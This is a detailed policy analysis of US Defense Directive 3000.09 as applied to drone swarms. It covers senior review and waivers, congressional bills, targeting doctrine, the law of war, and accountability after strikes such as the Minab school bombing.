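Just Security proposes a case that tests the definitions. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Suppose there were ten of them.

1. **The commander names the formation and an operator launches the drones.** The swarm is semi-autonomous, because a particular tank formation is one of the directive's own examples of a specific target group.
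2. **Time passes.** The swarm is still semi-autonomous, but the sighting is now a poor guide to where the tanks are. At 20 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of where the aircraft saw them, an area of about 140 square kilometres. Five minutes after the sighting, the area was less than 9 square kilometres.
3. **The drones arrive.** If they find the ten tanks still together, they can attack without asking anyone, and the swarm stays semi-autonomous.
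4. **A drone finds one tank under some trees instead.** The answer now depends on how the software knows that this is one of the ten. If a scout drone has followed the tank since the sighting, the original selection plausibly still covers it. If the software only recognises the model, the drone would be attacking a type of target, as an autonomous weapon does.
5. **The drone sends a picture and waits.** If the operator selects that tank, the swarm is semi-autonomous again for this attack.
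6. **The enemy jams the link.** The drone can't ask. A semi-autonomous swarm must leave the unidentified tank alone, and only a swarm approved as autonomous may attack it.

Step 4 is the difficult one. Just Security finds it uncertain whether the swarm could hunt for the individual tanks, and argues that doing so might break the chain of human judgement even if the commander had limited the search area. The directive's text supports that concern, because every weapon it covers has to stay within an intended area, and a commander who sets that limit has still chosen only a type of vehicle rather than a specific group.

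The directive's allowance for missiles that lock on after launch is a poor fit for drones that search 140 square kilometres, because it depends on what is in view "when the seeker activates". That test suits a missile that briefly scans one spot. An attack on a lone tank in an area shared with other tanks is therefore better described as autonomous. The case for applying the allowance is strongest when there are no other tanks for miles, since any tank the drones find then almost certainly belongs to the formation. If 30 other tanks share the area, only one in four does. The directive sets no minimum probability, so it can't settle every case between these two.

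The word "formation" is also ambiguous. The commander might have selected ten vehicles, which remain the same vehicles wherever they go, or a formation, which no longer exists once the tanks scatter. On the second reading, the drones would need a new selection even for a tank that a scout had followed all the way. The directive calls for a "discrete group" but does not specify whether the group has to stay together.

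### If the order is "any armoured vehicle in this area"

With this order the swarm is autonomous from launch. Just Security suggests only that such a broad description might not be specific enough. The directive is firmer. It excludes both general classes and specific types of target, so the swarm would still be autonomous if the order were narrowed to one model of tank.

The directive does not forbid the order, but senior officials would normally have to approve the swarm as an autonomous weapon before full development and again before use. If they have approved it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, a commander who gives this order breaks the directive, even though the drones and software are the same as in the formation case.

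The human-judgement standard still applies. The commander would exercise judgement by drawing the boundary, setting a time limit and finding out what else is inside the boundary. Armoured ambulances fit the description "any armoured vehicle", as do friendly armoured vehicles and wrecks. The commander at least knew that the formation had ten tanks and where they had been, but the broader order relies on a description and on the software's ability to apply it.

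The order also affects how companies design a swarm. If the department intends to use a swarm on orders like this one, the swarm has an autonomous mode and counts as autonomous for approval purposes, even when its commander names a single formation. A company that wants to keep its product in the semi-autonomous category therefore has reason to make the software reject such orders. This could be hard for an orchestrator that accepts ordinary speech, because a commander can describe a class of targets in many ways.

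### The dispute over judgement and control

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgement is or who decides. They are right that the level is unclear. The glossary defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix" but not human judgement.

The directive partly specifies who decides whether a weapon allows appropriate human judgement. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three named officials must verify that the design does. For semi-autonomous weapons, the service or agency that develops them is mainly responsible. Outsiders still can't tell what level of human judgement any of them would reject as too low.

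Congress may make human judgement a legal requirement but leave the same gap. The provisions in the annual defence bill do not detail what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

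Human Rights Watch also criticises the department for deleting the word "control" from several places in 2023. A Pentagon official told campaigners that this was for "technical accuracy", because people had asked how control differed from judgement. The deletion is weaker evidence of a change in targeting policy than it looks. The example Human Rights Watch gives concerned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, and the new version still covers interference by unauthorised parties. The department also kept the word where it matters most for targeting, in the requirement that semi-autonomous weapons retain "operator control" over the decision to select targets.

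Human Rights Watch has a stronger point about testing. In 2012 the department promised measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but in 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence" that they would. Scharre also calls this a softer requirement. The new wording may be more accurate, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but it also gives officials more room to approve a weapon with known weaknesses.

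The two sides also disagree about the definition of an "unintended engagement". It used to cover force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and it now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the department will no longer count a strike as unintended if it hits its target but also damages civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, which partly addresses the concern. The definition has another limit in the case of the scattered tanks, where an attack on a tank from a different formation might not count as unintended if the commander wanted to destroy any enemy tank.

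Human Rights Watch prefers a standard of "meaningful human control". In its view, "control" covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It wants states to adopt two bans that the directive does not contain, one on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control and one on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants states to regulate all other autonomous weapons.

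The replacement term, "meaningful human control", would be just as ambiguous, according to Just Security. Horowitz writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive. The bans would have a real effect, though, because no official could approve the weapons they covered.

Horowitz argues that the important judgement comes when a person authorises force, before the weapon is launched. The term "loop" suggests that someone monitors the weapon all the way to the target, which is not true even of ordinary missiles. In his example, a commander authorises an attack, a pilot fires a missile with AI-enabled targeting, and the missile finds the enemy aircraft using a camera and an algorithm. The people involved make the same decisions as they would for a radar-guided missile today, and he sees the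 more advanced seeker as the only difference.

The directive partly supports him. Before an autonomous weapon enters development, reviewers must check that its design allows judgement in "the envisioned planning and employment processes", and planning happens before launch. But the directive also requires interfaces that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets", which suggests that some decisions were expected to come after the order to attack.

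The comparison with missiles is also weaker for swarms. A missile usually reaches its target soon after someone decides to fire, so the situation has little time to change. Drones that search for an hour may attack in circumstances their commander never considered. Horowitz accepts that some cases are harder. He thinks autonomous weapons are easiest to imagine in a "clean" environment with few objects that a weapon could confuse, such as one where aircraft hunt enemy bombers. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission.

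Approving every strike does not guarantee good judgement. An operator who approves a group of 50 vehicles as targets after a six-second glance is using a semi-autonomous weapon, but has probably thought less about the attack than a commander who studies an empty stretch of sea for a day before releasing an autonomous swarm against warships. Horowitz describes appropriate judgement as "an informed human decision" before force is used. "Informed" sets a stricter requirement than anything in the directive's one-sentence standard. An official who took it seriously would ask how old the commander's information was and what the software could not recognise.

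### When the weapon is a network

Just Security is concerned that the directive's definitions may fit networks of machines poorly. It also finds it unclear where the directive would place "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI agents that plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation.

The directive's definitions still work for networked drones. Suppose an unarmed scout drone finds a vehicle and sends its position to an armed drone, which attacks it. The directive covers only the armed drone, which is autonomous if no person selected the vehicle. This test applies wherever in the network the targeting software runs.

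The directive's rules may not cover software that recommends targets. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and it leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. For example, a planning program could study a day of drone video and list 40 vehicles to attack, and an operator could accept the whole list with one click and send it to a swarm. The drones would be semi-autonomous because a person formally selected all 40 targets, even though the program made most of the real choices. If the program does not count as part of a weapon system, the directive's rules on testing, clear displays and explanations do not apply to it.

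If the program sent the same list straight to the drones, the swarm would be autonomous and would normally need senior approval. The operator's click is all that keeps it out of that category, even if the operator has not looked at any of the pictures. A tester could object that this is not the "informed" decision the interface rule is meant to ensure, but only if the department treats the list as part of the weapon's interface. The update could settle this by applying the directive to any software that proposes targets for an armed drone, even if the software is not itself a weapon.

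## How an autonomous weapon is approved

Suppose the Army wants a swarm of 40 one-way attack drones to find and destroy mobile missile launchers in a valley. It could build two versions with the same aircraft, cameras and warheads. In the first, a drone that finds a launcher sends the operator a picture and attacks only if the operator selects that launcher. In the second, the software selects the launchers. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Army can field the first version under ordinary acquisition rules, but the second normally needs approval from four senior officials.

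### Two runs through the flowchart

The directive contains a one-page flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs this "senior review". It has four questions, and a single yes sends the weapon back to the ordinary rules:

1. Is the weapon covered by an earlier approval, or does the department intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Does it defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and by attacking only equipment?
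3. Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and by attacking only equipment?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does?

For the version that waits for the operator, the answer to the first question is yes, so it needs no senior review. The Army must still test the swarm, have lawyers review it, train the operators and design it to allow appropriate human judgement. The department's buying rules are also supposed to require a written record of why the swarm needs no senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes senior review as also covering some semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts them unless the department also intends to use them autonomously.

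The answer to four of the flowchart's questions is no for the version that selects its own launchers, because it is new, chooses targets, attacks instead of defending, and carries explosives. Three officials must therefore approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US officer. It needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the flowchart, the department must not develop or field the system if the review doesn't end in approval.

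The officials must verify seven things at each stage. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it in planning and use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
| Time and area | The swarm will finish attacks within intended limits, or stop or ask | No separate check |
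| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and hacking | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Controls and training | No separate check | Operators can understand the controls, and adequate training and doctrine exist |
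| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics rules | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Two of the most important checks for a swarm, on its limits in time and area and on the risk to non-targets, appear only in the first review's list. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. If a company develops a swarm with its own money and sells the finished product, the department might hold only the second review. The Army's tests would still have to cover the limits on time and area, and a careful reviewer could raise both subjects when considering human judgement, but the three officials would not have to verify either one separately. This matters more as the Pentagon buys more finished commercial drones.

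The reviews can also come late. For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. The directive defines "fielding" as operational use, including of prototypes, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A company could therefore bring an autonomous swarm to a Crucible event without fielding approval. The leaders of Project Agincourt want to judge products partly by how they perform in combat, which is operational use, so an autonomous prototype would need approval or a waiver before a unit used it there.

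### Defensive swarms

Some weapons that choose their own targets are exempt. The Phalanx gun is covered by the exemption for weapons that defend crewed ships. A swarm of interceptor drones over an American base could also be exempt if an operator supervised it and it attacked only incoming drones and missiles.

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for bases and ships, which covers only "local defense" against attacks that are sudden or too numerous to handle. The paragraph on uncrewed vehicles includes neither condition. If the Army's launchers fire anti-aircraft missiles, an official could argue that a swarm sent to destroy them is "defending" the drones that will follow. That stretches the ordinary meaning of defence, and the swarm would still need an operator able to stop it. Even so, the paragraph doesn't limit how far from the protected drones the attack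 may take place. The updated directive could close this gap by repeating the two conditions.

### Who chooses the label

The directive requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit any weapon that needs senior approval. The Army therefore decides first whether its own swarm needs that approval. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing, AI and procurement offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked.

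The Army would avoid two reviews by calling the swarm semi-autonomous. An honest official could also choose the wrong label, because cases like the scattered tank formation have no clear answer. As a second check, regional commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one or to modify it to work that way.

Software updates raise the same problem after approval. A swarm needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive does not define "substantially". If the officials approved a swarm to hunt missile launchers and the Army also wants it to hunt supply lorries, its targets have clearly changed. It is less clear whether the Army needs a new review after retraining the software on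 better pictures of the same launchers.

Swarm Forge's "in-field learning" could change what a swarm recognises during a mission, and three senior officials can't review each change that quickly. They could instead approve a range of settings in advance, because a change within the scope of an approval needs no new review. The wider the range, the less they would know about how the swarm will behave in a particular mission.

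### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require the other reviewers to agree.

A waiver removes the two rounds of approval and the checks that go with them, but not the rules elsewhere in the directive on human judgement, testing, operator training and legal review. The Army would still have to meet those rules, but senior officials would not check that it had.

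The deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, may have conflicting responsibilities. According to one of two accounts, the office that oversees the Pentagon's unmanned systems reports to him. In that case, he would oversee the purchase of a swarm and also decide whether it could skip review. The research chief is in a similar position, because the AI office that ran the Swarm Forge solicitation now belongs to his part of the department. But the research chief can't approve a weapon alone, because the policy chief and the vice chairman must also agree.

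### Reviews on record and notices to Congress

There is no public list of weapons that have gone through senior review and no public count of waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When the department revised the directive in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

Little more has become public since then. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon for deployment. It found no reports to the contrary, but also no direct statement from the department. It adds that some projects could eventually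 produce such a weapon, such as Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. This suggests that no AI-enabled swarm was choosing its own targets in operations at the time, though officials may have approved one for development. The statement can't apply to every weapon, because the Phalanx selects targets in its automatic mode.

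Congress has required the department to tell lawmakers more through three annual defence acts, which the Congressional Research Service lists:

- **Changes to the directive.** Under section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, describe it and explain the reasons.
- **Approvals and deployments.** Under section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act, the secretary must send the committees a comprehensive report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
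- **Waivers.** Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, the department must notify Congress of any waiver it issues under the directive.

Members of the defence committees may therefore know much more than the public. But the Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth set up in January, can waive requirements that are not set by law. If the board, rather than the deputy secretary, waived senior review, it is unclear whether Congress would be told.

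### How well the review might work

The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense in 2023 generally saw the revised directive as a practical improvement. It grew from 15 pages to 24, and the flowchart and working group gave officials a procedure to follow instead of a vague requirement for review. The revision placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch believes the directive shows that the department takes its own procedures seriously, but considers it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

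These views are compatible. A clear procedure makes it more likely that the right people review a weapon, but they can still approve it. The directive sets no maximum error rate and bans no type of target, so approval depends heavily on who holds the four posts and what advice they get.

Reviewers must check that an autonomous weapon's AI is consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan for adopting AI safely. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), a GAO report published on 14 October 2026 found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April. The division responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten posts, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

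GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, officials must verify that there is an arrangement for monitoring it.

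These answers don't show that any autonomous weapon has avoided review. The ten projects come from more than 300, some were at an early stage, and some were not weapons. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's work, noted that the principles are in a memo, not in formal department instructions. Following them is therefore close to voluntary for most AI projects, whereas the directive requires an autonomous weapon to be consistent with the 2022 plan before it can be approved. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing problem and define the council's job, though officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

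### Bills to put the rule into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put both the human-judgement standard and the review process into law, so the department could no longer change them by rewriting its own directive. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, most of the text comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

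The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying a level, but it would require features that make judgement possible. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would also have to give them adequate data and record how it selected targets.

The 2023 directive leaves unclear whether someone must be able to call off a weapon after launch. The bill's requirement for a way to intervene would largely settle this. For the launcher-hunting swarm, engineers would have to plan for jamming. If a drone attacked an ambulance instead of a launcher, the records would let investigators find out why. The bill would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

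Liang describes the committee's bill as largely endorsing these weapons, and the bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only outright ban is on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed going further by banning the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills on military AI.

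The House bill is weaker because it would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the department. Negotiators had not published a final version by early December. If they adopt the Senate's text, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer set aside senior review. The bill would also give the department's chief weapons tester a large role in checking these weapons, in a year when the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

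### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

Section 3 of NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, which the department must then review every year. More than ten years passed between the original directive and its 2023 revision. Yearly reviews would help the policy keep up with AI, but companies that take several years to develop a weapon might have to meet rules that change during that time.

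The White House did not specify which parts of the directive should change. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's wider policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could include the requirement that three senior officials review a weapon twice. But it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly to weapons, this definition could demand more than the current directive, because nobody can correct a drone that has lost its communications link.

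The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. Its only reference to human oversight is a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. Hegseth could therefore comply by keeping the present standard, tightening it or loosening it.

No updated directive is publicly known as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In 2023 the department announced its revision in a press release, and Horowitz briefed reporters the same day, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). News reports up to 2 December 2026 contain no sign of a similar announcement or briefing. An undated web page by Tech Jack Solutions describes the update as "independently confirmed", but it offers no proof and shows 86 days left before the deadline. The company may have confused the ordered update with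 the 2023 revision.

The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. It may also have put sensitive parts in the classified annex that NSPM-11 required by the same date. If Hegseth signed an update on the last permitted day, section 251 required him to notify the defence committees by 3 October. A committee member could therefore clarify whether an update was issued by disclosing whether a notice arrived. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to how the department would review a swarm.

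The administration defends the memorandum by arguing that earlier governments slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new approach as a way to give troops the most advanced and reliable systems while ensuring responsible use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, calls the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service", though its criticism concerns government AI in general more than weapons review.

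In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, argued more specifically against a rushed rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then restrict the bases or close their airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack. Gallego asked whether the department had studied that possibility, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

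He makes a strong case about the harm a bad review could do, but he doesn't show that a 90-day rewrite must lead to one. A short update could clarify "specific target group" without changing the approvals, which is close to what Just Security recommends. The administration's complaint about bureaucracy is also hard to judge for these weapons, because there is no public example of senior review delaying one. The department could support the complaint by publishing how many weapons have entered review and how long each decision took, without revealing what any of them can do.

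## Targeting doctrine and the law of war

Under Directive 3000.09, officials decide whether US forces may have a swarm. To use it in an attack, commanders must also follow the military's targeting process and the law of war.

### How US forces choose what to attack

The armed forces share a set of procedures called joint targeting doctrine. The latest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV. The doctrine has six phases, and a swarm that selects its own targets would change most of them.

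| Phase | What people do for an ordinary strike | What would change with a swarm that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander decides what the attacks should achieve and sets limits | Little |
| 2. Target development | Analysts identify, check and rank particular targets | Analysts write a description, and software looks for objects that match it |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm | Planners estimate harm for a whole area, and software matches drones to targets |
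| 4. Decision | The commander approves targets and assigns forces | The commander approves a description, an area and a time limit |
| 5. Execution | Crews confirm the target, then strike or hold off | Software confirms and strikes, perhaps with a person watching |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the damage and whether to strike again | Software may judge the damage and send another drone |

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, "targeteers", lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all handled a target before a strike. Each has a chance to notice a mistake. With a swarm, most would still have work to do, but they would check a description, such as "mobile missile launcher", instead of a particular launcher. A lawyer can confirm that missile launchers are lawful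 targets but can't know what will be parked beside one an hour later.

Autonomy changes targeting least for "deliberate" targets, which planners choose in advance. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). If CENTCOM sent a swarm to fixed coordinates from this list, the software would decide little beyond the route and how the drones divide the work.

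"Dynamic" targets, such as mobile launchers, turn up or move too late for that process. Crews have to find, identify and strike them within phase five, where a swarm would take over the most decisions.

Software already does much of the work that precedes a strike. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and can suggest and rank targets. Before the US attack on Iran in February 2026, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times. If the Pentagon added a swarm that struck by itself, software would do much of the work of both preparing target lists and carrying out strikes, and people would have less time in between.

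### The April 2026 doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 to replace the September 2024 edition. Its contents are publicly known only through a Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It cites the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI as reasons US forces may need completely autonomous systems.

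The passages Bloomberg quotes don't specify which actions AI would initiate, and these could range from pointing a camera to firing a missile. If those actions include strikes, this would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

The doctrine also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output" and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It says relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide those guidelines. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. If a swarm strikes targets as it finds them, software would choose the exact timing of strikes for which the commander is responsible. To meet that responsibility, the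 commander would have to set a narrow time window before launch.

A Pentagon official, asked about this doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing what the department does now, while the new chapter covers what it may do later. The two would conflict only if "always" were a promise about future weapons, because a person who merely monitors a weapon is not in the loop in the usual sense.

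On the same day, Cameron Stanley, then the department's chief AI officer, came closer to a promise when he said a planned network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". But he was talking about software that informs commanders, and his statement doesn't cover every weapon the department may buy.

### The law of war over a populated valley

Three rules govern any attack. Distinction means directing attacks at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. These rules are part of customary law, which binds the United States even without a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies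 them to American strikes in Iran.

A commander might send a drone swarm that can search for two hours to hunt missile launchers in a valley with a road and two villages. The road could be empty when the search starts at 6 a.m. but have buses and children walking to school on it by 7:30.

**Distinction.** Before launching a swarm, a commander can establish that the enemy keeps launchers in a particular valley and find out how often the swarm's software mistakes a timber lorry for one. But a person or a program can establish that a particular vehicle is a launcher only at the moment of attack. If the software often confuses the two, the attack begins to look indiscriminate, because the commander can't claim to be directing it at military targets.

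A commander can estimate civilian harm in advance to judge proportionality, but the estimate goes out of date. If the commander expects ten strikes, each with a 1-in-20 chance of catching a civilian vehicle in the blast, the average is 0.5 civilian vehicles hit. If the chance later rises to 1 in 4, the average becomes 2.5. The military advantage can change too, because destroying a launcher usually gains less once it has fired its missiles.

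Software can count the people in an image, but it can't judge how many deaths would be justified to destroy a launcher. The commander can make that judgement beforehand and set a rule, such as "don't strike if anyone is within 50 metres". Such a rule is easy to program but crude. An overhead camera won't show people inside a bus or a house, and the rule applies equally to an empty launcher and to one about to fire at a city.

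**Precautions.** It is usually feasible for a person to look at the target before a strike if the radio link works and there is time, but not if the enemy has jammed the link. The commander knows before launch that this could happen, so most of the precautions have to be taken then. The commander could set the search to end at seven, choose smaller warheads, keep the drones away from the road, or program them to stop attacking if the link fails.

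The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest one to apply. It arises when it "becomes apparent" that a target is not military, which depends on someone noticing. If a drone films a school bus but its software has no category for school buses, the footage contains evidence that the target is not military, but nobody has seen it.

Existing weapons have a smaller version of this problem. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that nobody supervises a radar-guided missile after launch, and that the radar it hits could be on top of a school. He rightly considers such weapons far better than the area bombing of the Second World War, but they don't search a valley for two hours as the school day begins, as a swarm could.

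Lawyers who review a new weapon consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether anyone could direct it at a military target at all. A swarm that works well over open desert could pass this review, but its commander would still have to decide whether using it in a particular valley was lawful.

A swarm's effects depend on its software, which makes them harder for lawyers to predict than those of an artillery shell. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told Congress in September 2026 that small changes in input can make statistical AI produce very different results, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A legal review based on tests in one place may therefore be of little help to a commander in predicting how the swarm will behave in another.

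### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose one of the drones destroys a bus at 7:40. Under the doctrine the commander is responsible, but that does not make the commander guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch explains that a serious violation of the law of war is a war crime only if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly. A commander who knew when children went to school and still let the swarm search for targets until 8:00 may have been reckless. If the commander set the search to end at 7:00 but a software fault kept one drone attacking, it is hard to identify anyone with criminal intent.

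The company that wrote an autonomous weapon's software is unlikely to be held responsible for what the weapon does. In testimony prepared for an Irish parliamentary committee, Bonnie Docherty, a weapons specialist who lectures at Harvard Law School, argued that both operators and companies would be difficult to hold accountable for the unpredictable actions of "a machine they cannot understand" (Irish Examiner, *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*). JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law on who bears responsibility has not kept up with these weapons.

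If the strike broke the law of war, the United States would still owe full reparation, including compensation, even if no court convicted anybody. The most serious gap is therefore in individual punishment. That gap exists without autonomous weapons too, because a pilot's honest mistake isn't a war crime either. A swarm could widen it by replacing human decisions, which a court can examine, with software faults that nobody intended.

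Around 2024, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The evidence that AI chose the targets comes from the drones' Ukrainian maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. If that is accurate, the remaining human decision was which area to attack, and whoever chose it had to be sure that no civilians were there, because the drones would not check.

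In the second, on 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and left its software to choose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, exploded nearby and killed three civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, which relays a New York Times investigation. People still decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and investigators can question that decision without understanding the software.

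Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that go beyond individual human intent, because present law governs human decisions. The Zaporizhzhia case shows that present law can still apply to the choice of place and time. His argument is stronger for cases like the bus, in which the commander made reasonable choices and the machine failed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The strike is the best-known American targeting error of that year, and it did not involve a swarm or any other autonomous weapon. The Los Angeles Times reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Military Times gives at least 168 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

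The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite pictures suggest that builders had finished walling it off by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 the target record still described the site as a Guard facility.

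What is publicly known about AI's part is limited:

- **On the record.** Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He did not link them to the school.
- **From unnamed officials.** Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times.
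- **Not established.** Nobody has shown that Maven first proposed the school. A former senior defence official warned against assuming so, because the site had probably been on target lists for years, as Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, notes. It is also unknown whether people working without Maven would have caught the error.

In March, Albergotti reported that sources blamed human analysts, not AI. This is compatible with the later accounts, because people failed to update the record, and others may then have relied on software to detect the error. Palantir denies that its product, Maven, was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence. Some staff expected Maven to catch such flaws, which helps explain the mistake.

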